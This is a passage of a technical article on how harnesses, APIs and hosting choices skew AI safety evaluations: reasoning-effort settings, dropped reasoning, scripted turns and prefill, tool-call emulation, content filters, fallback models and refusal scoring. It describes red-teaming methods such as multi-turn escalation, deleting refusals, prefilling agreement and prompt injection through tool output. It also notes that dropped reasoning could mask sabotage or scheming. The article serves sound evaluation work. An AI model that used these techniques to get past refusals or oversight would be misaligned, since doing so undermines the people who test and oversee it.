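The cause was batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first. When the company used code that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the run took 42 seconds instead of 26.

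Two responses can differ in wording and still get the same verdict. Larsen's results are closer to what a safety tester needs to know because they track the verdict, and 5 to 12 percent of prompts changed label between runs at temperature 0. The judge caused some of those changes, including at least nine of the 81 for Qwen 2.5. A dropped seed makes a run harder to repeat exactly but doesn't favour one system over another, so for a safety score it is a smaller problem than a dropped temperature.

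### One effort value, many amounts of reasoning

Reasoning effort is now the setting testers are most likely to vary, and providers define it differently. Some accept named levels, some a token budget, and some only an on/off switch. Inspect offers seven values, from "none" to "max", and translates each into a setting the provider accepts. The table shows some of the translations that UK AISI documents, along with each model's default effort.

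| Model | "low" becomes | "high" becomes | "max" becomes | If unset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | low | high | max | medium |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | high | max | medium |
| Claude 3.7 to 4.5 | 4,096 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | not listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low | high | high | medium |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | low, which DeepSeek runs at high | high | max | high |
| Mistral's reasoning models | high | high | high | off |
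| Kimi K3 | max | max | max | max |

If a tester sets the effort to "low" for every model, perhaps to save money, Inspect would run GPT-6 Astra at low, DeepSeek V4 Pro at high and Kimi K3 at max. This is reasonable behavior, because Kimi K3 accepts only one value and Inspect must either translate the others or refuse to run the test.

Even when an effort level reaches the model unchanged, it does not fix the amount of reasoning. For GPT-5.6 models the level is a ceiling, and a model may not reason at all on a prompt it classifies as easy, even at a high setting. A blunt request for something plainly forbidden might well count as easy, in which case an "effort: high" safety test would include many replies written without reasoning.

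For models that need a token budget, OpenRouter calculates one from the reply's token limit:

budget = token limit × ratio, but at least 1,024 and at most 128,000.

The ratio is 0.2 for "low", 0.5 for "medium" and 0.8 for "high". With a token limit of 4,000, "high" gives a budget of 3,200 tokens. With a limit of 40,000, "low" gives 8,000. A test at low effort can thus allow two and a half times as much reasoning as another test at high effort, because of a field that looks unrelated. (A model can also spend its whole limit on reasoning and return an empty reply.)

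Some layers change the effort value after a request fails. When Inspect sends a request through a LiteLLM proxy and the model rejects the effort value, Inspect retries with the highest accepted value below the requested one. If there is none, it uses the lowest accepted value above it, and if the model takes no effort setting, it leaves the field out. Inspect warns only once, which is easy to miss in a run of several thousand prompts.

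### When "none" leaves reasoning on

"None" is the least reliable of the seven values. GPT-6 Astra returns an error for it. Thinking can't be disabled on Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's API returns an error for a request that tries. Inspect avoids this error by leaving the field out, so the model reasons at its default level. Inspect also leaves the field out for Claude Opus 4.6, but that model doesn't think unless the request enables it, so reasoning is off.

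Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects a request to disable thinking, so Inspect sends the model's lowest setting, which removes the thinking before the answer but keeps short progress notes between tool calls. Google's Pro models and Meta's Muse Spark models keep thinking, and Inspect logs a warning for both. On Groq and Ollama, two services for running open models, Inspect omits the value, and a model that always reasons still does.

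When testers run an open model on their own server, the effort field may have no effect. For example, a switch in the chat template controls thinking on Qwen3-8B, and testers have to set it separately.

Even the switch that turns thinking off works imperfectly. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which developers can run with or without thinking, on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. With thinking on, the model solved 63 percent of the problems and wrote an average of 11,394 tokens per problem. With thinking off, it solved 24 percent but still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens. The model had learned to reason less and to present its reasoning differently, but had not fully learned to stop. Even if every layer of software passes on the "off" setting correctly, the model may therefore still do some reasoning.

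### Defaults and how they move

Testers who leave reasoning effort unset get the provider's default. In UK AISI's list, the default is none for Mistral Medium, minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, low for Grok 4.3, medium for most OpenAI models, high for Claude Fable 5, and max for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

There is a good case for leaving the effort field unset, because most customers will never change it and so will use the model at its default. But a comparison at defaults reflects the provider's choice of effort as well as the model's training. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium. If the newer model refused fewer harmful requests at these defaults, the tester could not tell whether the cause was its training or its lower effort.

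Documented defaults can also disagree with what a tester sees. *Reasoning* lists medium as the default effort for GPT-5.4-mini. But *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports that a set of attacks on that model succeeded substantially less often when repeated with the effort explicitly set to medium than at the default. If the default had already been medium, setting it should have changed nothing. The first run may have used less reasoning than Inspect's list suggests, or some other part of the request may have changed between runs. Either way, readers can't tell from a log that records "default" which effort produced the score.

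### Hosts that ignored the setting

A well-documented case of lost reasoning effort involves gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists adjustable reasoning effort among the model's features. Because the weights are open, many companies host the model, and customers might expect the same answers from each.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ran the 2025 AIME problems 32 times on each host with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025) reported the scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* on August 15 and again five days later, after some hosts had made fixes.

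| Host | August 15 | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks, Together and three others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure was running an old version of vLLM that did not apply the effort setting, so every request ran at medium. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure matched the leaders. The dropped field had caused the entire 13-point gap, and no customer had received an error.

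A lost reasoning-effort setting does not explain every gap in the table. Willison had no explanation for what went wrong at Amazon, whose score fell slightly between the two dates. Another host, CompactifAI, scored 36.7 percent, probably because it serves compressed versions of models. A tester who sees one host scoring below the others can conclude that something differs, but needs the host's help to find out what.

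These are mathematics scores, and safety scores might react differently. The blogger ndurner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that security evaluation scores for the smaller gpt-oss-20b differed, sometimes by 10 percentage points or more, depending on how the model was run. This suggests that the problem extends beyond mathematics, but it doesn't show that reasoning effort caused the differences.

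OpenRouter had a similar fault for longer. Until June 22, 2026, it ignored the effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models, so a tester who compared "low" and "high" would have found no difference and might have concluded that effort doesn't matter. The same code now gives a different result. OpenRouter also lets a second field, verbosity, set the effort on these models, and verbosity takes precedence if a request contains both. A harness that sets verbosity to get shorter answers would also reduce the reasoning.

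### Whether reasoning changes refusals

Evidence from open models casts doubt on the idea that a model with more time to think will notice more harmful requests. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) compared four open models with thinking on and off. They used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse, took 32 replies to each prompt in each mode, and recorded whether most of the replies were refusals.

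Between 70 and 97 percent of prompts kept the same majority verdict. Where the verdict changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern for system prompts, which had more effect on how readily a model refuses than on how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

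Ri and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the thinking could still change the outcome once a model had begun. They cut each chain of thought short at some fraction of its length and sampled eight final answers from that point. With q as the share of those answers that were refusals, they calculated

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q),

averaged over many chains. The value is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. After only the first fifth of the thinking, it was already below 0.2 for every model. If every chain had the same q, a value of 0.2 would mean that about one answer in 19 disagreed with the rest.

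Making the models think past their natural stopping point did not help either. This gives some reason to expect that a modest change in effort, say from medium to high, matters less for refusals than turning thinking on or off. But all four models are moderately sized, and Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts because the models' scores on standard tests left too little room to see differences.

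Two other studies disagree about whether thinking makes models safer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) sent 2,000 harmful queries to Qwen3 models and found more harmful answers with thinking on at every size tested. The share of harmful answers rose from 35.4 to 41.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3 to 35.6 percent at 14 billion, and from 30.9 to 41.5 percent at 32 billion. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that thinking makes mid-sized models safer and larger ones riskier.

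The studies used different prompts and scored different things. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* used one classifier to judge whether the answer was unsafe. Gao and colleagues averaged ten measures, several of which give credit for what the model writes while it thinks, such as recognising the user's intent. A model could do well on those and still give a harmful answer. The single classifier is therefore more relevant to a tester who cares about the answer, and its result on Qwen3-8B agrees with that of Ri and colleagues.

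For larger commercial models the effects look small. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the two modes on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models, and the share of requests the models refused moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. The wording of Qwen3-32B's refusals did change. The share that gave no explanation fell from 18.3 to 8.9 percent, and the share that gave an ethical reason rose from 75.4 to 82.9 percent. A harness that detects refusals by looking for stock phrases might record a change in style as a change in safety.

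Raising reasoning effort had a similarly small effect in one test of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra 19.4 percent of the time at low effort and 17.6 percent at high effort.

These results give testers no single correction for a score from the wrong mode, so it is better to treat the two modes as separate systems. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) does this for models that accept both images and text, reporting attack success rates and rates of wrongly refused harmless requests separately for thinking on and thinking off. Developers sometimes report both modes too, as in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers refusals of harmful requests under both standard and extended thinking.

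### Dangerous capabilities

Safety testers also measure what a model could do if someone misused it, and reasoning effort has a much clearer effect on these tests. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. All three solved more tasks as effort rose. If a host ignored a request for maximum effort, or an adapter lowered it, the test would understate what the model can do. That is the dangerous kind of error here, because a developer might release the model based on the result.

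The same results show that an effort label means little across models. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra solved 72.2 percent of the tasks on its first attempt and used about 34,000 output tokens per attempt. At max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.8 percent and used about 242,000. Setting both models to "medium" would not equalise the number of tokens used or the money spent.

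## Turns, conversation history and tool calls

Most harnesses treat a conversation as a list of messages that the tester controls. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so for every new turn the harness resends the whole list with the new message added. The tester can change the list, for example by deleting a refusal, rewording an earlier question or inserting an assistant turn that the model never wrote.

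Many safety tests depend on that freedom, or on some other feature that not every system has.

| Safety test | What it needs from the interface |
|---|---|
| Leading a model towards a harmful request over several turns | Earlier replies that reach the model marked as its own |
| Deleting a refusal and trying again from the same point | History the tester can edit |
| Seeing whether a model continues misconduct that a transcript has begun | Assistant turns the tester can invent |
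| Starting the model's reply with words of agreement | A reply the tester can begin |
| Long agent tasks, including many tests of dangerous capabilities | Reasoning that carries over from one step to the next |
| Prompt injection | Tool output marked as tool output |
| Examining what a model would write in a harmful tool call | A way to force the call |

PyRIT is Microsoft's library for probing AI systems for weaknesses. According to a comment in its *Source code for pyrit.prompt_target.common.prompt_chat_target*, some attack algorithms need to delete the last message or set the conversation history themselves. OpenAI's chat interface accepts a made-up history, but its realtime chat and its older text-completion interface do not.

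### One test by three routes

Suppose a test checks whether a model that has agreed to a dubious request will go through with it. A user asks for a fake bank email for staff training. In a scripted turn, the assistant agrees and asks which bank. The user then names a bank and asks for a link to a page that collects passwords.

| Route | What the harness sends | What the model reads before its final reply |
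|---|---|---|
| Resending | All three turns in one request | The request, an agreement marked as its own, and the follow-up |
| Flattening | One user message | A single user turn that quotes the request and an assistant's agreement, then gives the follow-up |
| Server session | The request, then the follow-up with a session identifier | The request, whatever the model really replied, and the follow-up |

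Only resending delivers the test as written. When PyRIT flattens a conversation, it writes the earlier turns as labelled lines under the heading "Conversation History" and puts the last message under "Current Message". The model then receives a user's account of what an assistant said, which any user could have typed, so it has less reason to treat the agreement as its own. The labels can also change an answer, as they did for ModelGauge's word counter. According to Microsoft's *pyrit message normalizer*, a lone message passes through unchanged, so in a live conversation the model would receive the opening question in its normal form and every later turn as a quoted transcript.

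In a server session, the scripted agreement never reaches the model. If the model refused the first request, the follow-up names a bank as if answering a question that wasn't in the model's reply. A harness that logged its own script would record that agreement instead of the refusal.

According to Microsoft's *Target Capabilities*, if a system takes only one turn, the PyRIT library raises an error by default and flattens the conversation only if the tester allows it. PyRIT offers no workaround for a system whose history can't be edited, because rewriting the prompt can't imitate an editable history. It can also probe a live system to find out what it supports, but the probe checks only that the system accepts the request, so a system that took a list of messages and read only the last one would pass.

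Server sessions are becoming more common. Developers can pass OpenAI's newer interface an identifier for the conversation instead of the messages (Goedecke, *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API*). Anthropic added a similar feature, message threads, in November 2026. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a test that waits for a human to write the next attack could lose it. Some testing tools support both methods. The one described in Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-turn Attack Support* either resends the full history or extracts a session identifier from each response and adds it to the next request.

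Anthropic and OpenAI both still let a client resend the conversation history, and a tester who needs to edit turns should do this. With OpenAI's newer interface, Inspect resends the history and by default stores nothing on the server, although Inspect's table of options lists storage as on by default.

Resending can also fail if the system requires user and assistant turns to alternate, as the modified Gemma 2 template described earlier does. A test with two user messages in a row then needs an adapter that merges them or inserts a filler reply. Merging hides that the user wrote twice, and a filler reply adds an assistant turn that the test never specified.

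### Reasoning that gets lost between turns

A reasoning model's history includes both the visible messages and the private reasoning it writes before its replies and between tool calls. Developers train many such models to build on this reasoning later, but the standard chat format has no field for it.

*Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) explains that OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, drops the model's reasoning between calls, while the Responses API keeps it, either on OpenAI's server or in encrypted items that the developer sends back. GPT-5 scored 5 percent better through the Responses API on TAUBench, a test of customer-service agents, and Coffey and Mital attribute the whole gain to preserved reasoning. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3 percent gain on internal tests.

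MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, reported larger effects for its M2 model. Soon after the release, it found that many users' software was discarding the model's earlier reasoning, which it blamed on the Chat Completions format. It published scores with the reasoning kept and dropped.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
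| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax gives no error ranges, so the software result could be noise, but the first two gaps are hard to explain that way. One plausible reason for the pattern is that programming work is saved in the files, while a half-finished search strategy may exist only in the model's reasoning.

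OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one such case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its official harness is generic because its designers believe that a simple harness exposes models' shortcomings and makes comparisons fairer. After every move, the harness discarded the model's reasoning and kept only the past moves with brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest messages.

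GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary instead of deleting them. The score rose to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports no run with only one of the two changes, so how much each contributed is unknown. OpenAI also says it had previously traced low scores on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

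OpenAI and MiniMax both want developers to use their preferred interfaces, and they chose which results to publish. Goedecke argues that the Responses API exists mainly to help OpenAI hide its models' reasoning, and Coffey and Mital list competition among the reasons for hiding it. Still, the mechanism is simple, and two competing companies report an effect in the same direction.

Discarding reasoning after every move applies the same rule to all models, but it isn't as fair as it looks because it puts models trained to rely on that reasoning at a greater disadvantage. On a dangerous-capability test, the resulting low score understates what the model can do in practice, since customers and attackers can use it with its reasoning intact. The same problem could affect tests of sabotage or scheming. A model will struggle to carry out a hidden plan if it loses that plan after every step, and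 the tester might mistake this for good behaviour. These measurements cover only capability, so they don't show how much a sabotage score would change.

Inspect has a setting for how much earlier reasoning to replay. According to UK AISI, it can be "none", "all", "last" or "auto" (the default). The choice of interface also affects reasoning. Meta's Muse Spark models keep their reasoning across turns only through a Responses interface, which Inspect uses unless the tester switches it off. On Chat Completions, GPT-6 Luna can call tools only with reasoning turned off, so a harness limited to that interface can't test the model as a reasoning agent.

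Sometimes the mismatch removes a model from the comparison. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's testing tools handled best, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Readers can at least see that a model is missing, but a score doesn't show them that a model lost its reasoning during the test.

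### Anthropic's prefix check

Even if a harness sends all the reasoning back, the model may not be able to use it. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted thinking blocks. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block can become unusable if the model, the account or anything before the block in the conversation changes.

The API detects the first of these with what Anthropic calls the prefix check. Suppose a conversation contains two questions, each followed by a thinking block and a reply, and the tester rewords the second question before continuing. The first block remains valid because nothing before it has changed, but the second fails the check. Changing the system prompt or the tool list would invalidate both blocks, because those come first. Deleting the last exchange would not invalidate the blocks that remain, so by this rule an attack that removes a refusal and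 tries again should still work.

The result of a failed check depends on the model and even on the age of the account.

| Situation | What Anthropic's API does |
|---|---|
| Edited history, Claude Fable 5.2, any account | Returns an error by default |
| Edited history, Claude Opus 5.5, account created on or after August 31, 2026 | Returns an error by default |
| Edited history, Claude Opus 5.5, older account | Accepts the request by default |
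| Conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5 | Drops the blocks, and the request succeeds |
| Claude Fable 5.2 blocks sent from an unlinked account | Drops the blocks, and the request succeeds |

Two institutes could therefore run the same edited conversation on Claude Opus 5.5, with one getting an error and the other a score. A tester can avoid the error by asking the API to drop the failing blocks, but the model then answers without the reasoning they contained.

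Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* help article says the check exists because a user could edit the text before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt the block and print its reasoning. Companies could then train rival models on that reasoning, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic acknowledges that developers also edit history for legitimate reasons. The check also affects safety testers, although it wasn't aimed at them.

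For a tester, the silent drops are worse than the errors. If one institute publishes a transcript from Claude Fable 5.2 and another replays it from an unlinked account, the request contains every block but the model reads none of them. A similar loss can occur within a single run when Inspect retries a refused request on a fallback model, because none of the fallback models that Anthropic permits can read the refusing model's thinking. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the API returns a list of the dropped blocks if the request includes a particular beta header. A harness could make the loss visible by storing this list with each reply.

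Scripted histories in plain text still work, because they contain no thinking blocks to check. But a scripted turn lacks the reasoning that would have come with a real one.

### Scripted turns and prefill

Testers write assistant turns to put a model in situations it would rarely reach on its own. In a misalignment-continuation test, for instance, the transcript shows the assistant already doing something seriously wrong, and the tester checks whether the model continues. The method works best if the model treats those turns as ones it wrote.

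In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption. They asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered consistently across seven rephrasings. They then inserted text that argued for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply, or an earlier assistant turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its text.

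Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions that argued against its usual choice, depending on where the text appeared, and never flagged an untouched conversation. Wang and colleagues summarise such results as

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of inserted text detected + share of untouched text accepted),

which gives 50 percent for guessing and about 68 percent for Opus 4.5's best case, ½ (0.35 + 1).

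Models often returned to their usual answer without identifying the insertion. When the text was inserted in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 did so in 25 percent of trials, about half of the 48.6 percent in which it returned to its usual answer. Models were much more likely to return to their usual answer when the text argued against it, so their ordinary habits probably explain much of the effect. In a safety test, a model might abandon scripted misconduct because it was never inclined to misbehave, or because the words didn't seem to be its own. In the second case, the score would be too favourable, because the model might continue misconduct it had started itself.

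In misalignment-continuation tests, Opus 4.5 disowned the scripted turns in 88 percent of transcripts when asked. Wang and colleagues had no comparable misconduct written by the model itself to use as a control. In a separate experiment on ordinary conversations, models that were simply told to continue almost never remarked on the replaced turns, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

The harness can reveal that a turn is scripted. When Inspect reloaded a saved conversation, it added tags to GPT-5.2's assistant messages. The tags were visible only in the raw API requests, so a tester reading the transcript in the usual viewer would not have seen them. Opus 4.5 cited the tags when it judged who had written the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models claimed the turns as their own.

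Prefill extends scripting to the start of the model's next reply. Anthropic's *Messages* gives the example of a multiple-choice question with a reply that begins "The best answer is (", which makes a letter the natural next token. In safety testing, a tester might prefill agreement to a harmful request to see whether the model's refusal depends on how its reply begins.

Anthropic has removed this feature from newer models. In the forum thread *Discourse AI*, a user whose software had worked with Claude 4.5 got an error from Claude 4.6 that the conversation "must end with a user message". Anthropic warns that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5 for the same reason. The restriction applies only to the last message, so a tester can still invent earlier assistant turns and then ask the model to continue. This tests something different, because the model begins a new reply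 instead of finishing a sentence.

Limited support for prefill also affects which models researchers can study. Wang and colleagues found 22 models on OpenRouter that allowed prefill, and only eight of those had enough consistent preferences for the main experiment. Some closed models don't allow prefilled reasoning, so the researchers put an opening thinking tag in the visible reply. They acknowledge that this is not equivalent to the models' hidden reasoning.

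Scoring a rejected prefill as a successful defence is reasonable in a test of the product, since an attacker using the same API would get the same error, but it doesn't measure how the model would respond to the attack. Suppose a suite contains four kinds of attack in equal numbers, and the model would comply with 40 percent of the prefill attacks and 10 percent of the others. The full attack success rate is 17.5 percent. If the API rejects prefill, the measured rate is 7.5 percent when the tester counts the errors as refusals and 10 percent when the tester leaves them out. A fall from 17.5 to 7.5 percent could look like better safety training even if the model's training were unchanged. Open models don't have this barrier, because anyone who runs the weights can start the reply.

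### Tool calls

In an agent test, the harness sends a list of tools with the messages. The model replies with a structured request to use one, the harness runs the tool, and the output goes into the history as a separate kind of message.

Some models or hosts don't support this format, so the harness emulates it in text. It describes the tools in the prompt, specifies a text format for calling them, and searches the reply for calls in that format. Inspect does this by default for Llama models on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and offers it as an option on Together, Fireworks and SambaNova. The same Llama model could therefore use emulated tool calls on Azure and native ones elsewhere.

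Emulation adds a way to fail that has little to do with the task. A model that chooses the right action but misplaces a bracket may get no result from the tool, and on a dangerous-capability test that failure makes the model look safer than it is.

An emulator that puts tool output into a user message can also distort prompt-injection tests. Tool output ranks below the user's words in the instruction hierarchy, and Anthropic tells developers to send untrusted files only in tool-result blocks. In a user message, an instruction hidden in the output arrives with the user's authority. A high attack success rate might then result from the missing tool-output marker, and a product with native tools might resist the same attack.

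Native tools can also differ between hosts. For Claude Opus 5.5, Inspect uses a newer set of computer-control tools on Anthropic's own API and an older tool on Amazon Bedrock. With the newer set, the model can request several actions in one turn, and Inspect stops at the first one that fails. The logs record actions from both versions in the same form, so a reader comparing two runs could easily miss the difference.

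Some tests also force the model to call a tool. A tester might require a call to a payment tool and check the recipient and amount, or require a judge model to give its verdict through a tool so that software can read it. Several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, return an error when a request forces a tool call. DeepSeek's API rejects such requests while the model is thinking, and Meta's API accepts only "auto", which lets the model decide whether to call a tool. For DeepSeek and Meta models, Inspect changes a forced choice to "auto" and sends the request. Inspect's documentation mentions a warning for several other fields that Meta doesn't support, but not for this one.

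With "auto", the model can reply in prose instead of calling a tool. If it does so in the payment test, a scorer that counts harmful calls would record none, and the DeepSeek model would appear safer than one that was forced to make the call. Turning off DeepSeek's thinking allows forced calls again, but then the tester is measuring the model without its reasoning.

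## How refusals, blocked replies and empty replies are recorded

An adapter can discard the information that explains why no answer came back when it translates a reply. A safety test usually gives credit for any reply with nothing harmful in it, but at least four events can produce such a reply, and only one of them is a refusal by the model.

| Event | What the harness receives | What a tester can infer |
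|---|---|---|
| The model writes a refusal | Ordinary text, such as an apology | The model declined this request |
| A content filter blocks the prompt or reply | A special label, an error or an empty reply | Something outside the model stopped the exchange |
| Reasoning uses up the token limit | An empty reply, often with a label for the limit | Nothing about whether the model would have complied |
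| The provider returns an error or restricts the account | An error, or a refusal of every prompt | Nothing about this prompt |

A content filter is a separate classifier or rule that blocks a prompt or reply. The provider can change it without retraining the model, and another company hosting the same model may run a different filter or none.

### Labels on the reply

Most providers attach a short label, called a stop reason, to each reply to show why the text ended. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists separate labels for ending naturally, reaching the token limit and being stopped by several kinds of filter. A harness that covers many providers has to fit all their labels into one set.

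Meta's API signals a policy block with an error code, a stop reason, or a special refusal part inside the message, depending on the interface and whether the reply is streamed. Inspect converts all three to the label "content_filter". When Meta's model itself writes a refusal, the reply doesn't get this label, so a scorer has to recognise the refusal from the text.

Anthropic's newer models come with classifiers that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API then sends a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". The response contains no text if the classifier acted before the model produced any output. Anthropic warns that developers who monitor only error rates won't notice these refusals.

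Inspect labels them "content_filter" too, but here the label may cover more cases than it does for Meta. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that refusals by the model itself can also have the stop reason "refusal", and that a category field identifies the classifier behind a block. The field is empty when a refusal fits no named category, so it doesn't always show whether the model or a classifier declined.

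The category can also show that a block was unrelated to the harm under test. One of Anthropic's categories, "reasoning_extraction", covers prompts that ask the model to write out its private reasoning, for example in a scratchpad section or a "reasoning" field in JSON. Test authors often include such requests. A harness that requested a scratchpad from every model could record a Claude model as refusing a harmful request when the scratchpad request, not the harmful one, had triggered the classifier.

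A classifier can also interrupt a reply partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, which is good advice for a product. For a safety tester, though, the partial text is evidence, because a user watching the reply appear may already have read something harmful. A harness that discards this text would score the reply as safe, while one that sends it to a judge might not.

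### Errors and restricted accounts

Error codes, like stop reasons, are not uniform. On Meta's API, the code 403 (the web's standard code for "forbidden") can mean that Meta has restricted the account after repeated policy violations. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), where several models classified requests for malicious code, a 403 meant that the company hosting gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter had rejected a prompt before the model read it. This happened with 123 prompts. The researchers then sent harmless messages such as "Say OK" to the same model with the same key, and these went through, which ruled out an outage or a restricted key.

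The same check would reveal a restricted Meta account. During a restriction, every request for a streamed reply (one that arrives in pieces) returns a refusal, even if the prompt is harmless. A harness that counted these refusals would report a perfect safety score. Safety testers are unusually likely to encounter a restriction because they send thousands of harmful prompts. According to Inspect's documentation, if every item in a run ends in "content_filter", the cause is more likely a restricted key than the content policy.

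A restriction can also cover less than a whole account. Since October 2026, platforms that resell access to Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for, so that Anthropic can restrict that customer alone. A tester who goes through such a platform could lose access while the platform's other customers kept theirs. To find out about the restriction, the tester would have to ask the platform, which can look it up.

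### Empty replies

An empty reply is the hardest to interpret later, because a block and an exhausted token limit both leave an empty string. If the adapter keeps only the text, nobody can tell afterward which one occurred.

*GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, reports that gpt-oss-20b gave no usable output on over 90 percent of items. Most of these failures were empty or null replies, which the study counted as refusals caused by the model's safety training. Safety training may well be the cause, since the items contained content that breaks moderation rules. But gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, so its replies would also be empty if the reasoning had used up the token limit. The stop reasons would help distinguish these explanations.

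Even when the cause of an empty reply is known, readers can credit the wrong component for it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested defences that developers add around a model. One attack hid harmful requests in code. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it triggered the API's own content filter, which returned empty replies to 82 to 93 percent of prompts whichever defence was in place. The judge counted these replies as refusals, so the attack success rate was close to zero. A reader who saw only that rate might credit the added defence rather than the filter.

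### Filter settings chosen by the harness

Some filters are adjustable, so the harness has to choose a setting or accept the provider's. Google lets customers set how readily its filters block categories such as harassment, hate speech and dangerous content. Inspect sets these filters to "none" by default, which allows everything. (Its documentation lists five categories but says that the default covers "all four", so a tester interested in the fifth should set it explicitly.)

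Even when the safety setting is "None", Google runs filters that customers can't adjust, including one for prohibited content (mostly child sexual abuse material) and one for sensitive personal information. These filters can still block replies from a Gemini model tested through Inspect.

Switching off the adjustable filters makes sense for testing how the model behaves. It may also match many customers' settings, because Google turns them off by default for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. But a school that has set every filter to its strictest level uses a different system from the one tested, and the score may make the school's system look less safe than it is.

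HELM once handled this by putting the filter setting in the model's name, so that anyone who copied the name also copied the setting. Its 2024 results for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark built from companies' policies and government regulations, included a folder for a model named "gemini-1.5-flash-001-safety-block-none", which is still visible on a server at Stanford NLP.

### When another model answers

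A developer can have the API pass a declined Claude request to a fallback model. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect supports this. If a tester requests Claude Fable 5 and names Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback, Opus 4.8 answers whatever Fable 5's classifiers decline. The reply arrives in a single response, and a results table that lists the run under "Claude Fable 5" would contain answers from both models.

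Anthropic's response includes the name of the model that answered, and Inspect records both this model and the one requested. A harness that keeps only the text would lose the name of the answering model. Since July 2026, developers can also let Anthropic choose the fallback model based on the refusal category. Anthropic does not publish this routing for each model, so the response is a tester's only way to learn which model answered.

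When a block leads a fallback model to answer, Anthropic's API sends later turns in the conversation straight to that model for about an hour. If a multi-turn attack triggers a classifier on its second turn, the fallback model may therefore answer all the remaining turns. Because no model declined those later turns, their responses contain no handover marker, but they still name the model that replied.

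The amount of traffic can also affect the score. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit (the provider's cap on requests in a given time), the API returns the original refusal. A tester who runs many prompts in parallel might record more refusals than one who runs them slowly.

Fallbacks work only on some routes. Inspect ignores the option, with a warning, for Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and for requests sent in batches. Claude's own apps switch models automatically after a block on a Fable model, according to Anthropic, whereas API customers have to set this up. A test through the API with default settings therefore records a refusal where a user of the app might get an answer. (Web interfaces can add moderation of their own.)

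A provider can also substitute a model when nothing has gone wrong. DeepSeek retired the name deepseek-v4-flash on September 10, 2026, and now answers requests for it with the newer V4.1 Flash. Runs from August and October with identical configuration files would therefore test different models.

### One hundred prompts, four scores

Suppose a test sends a system 100 harmful prompts. The model complies with 10 and refuses 60, a filter blocks 20, and 10 replies come back empty because reasoning used up the token limit. The attack success rate depends on which prompts the tester counts.

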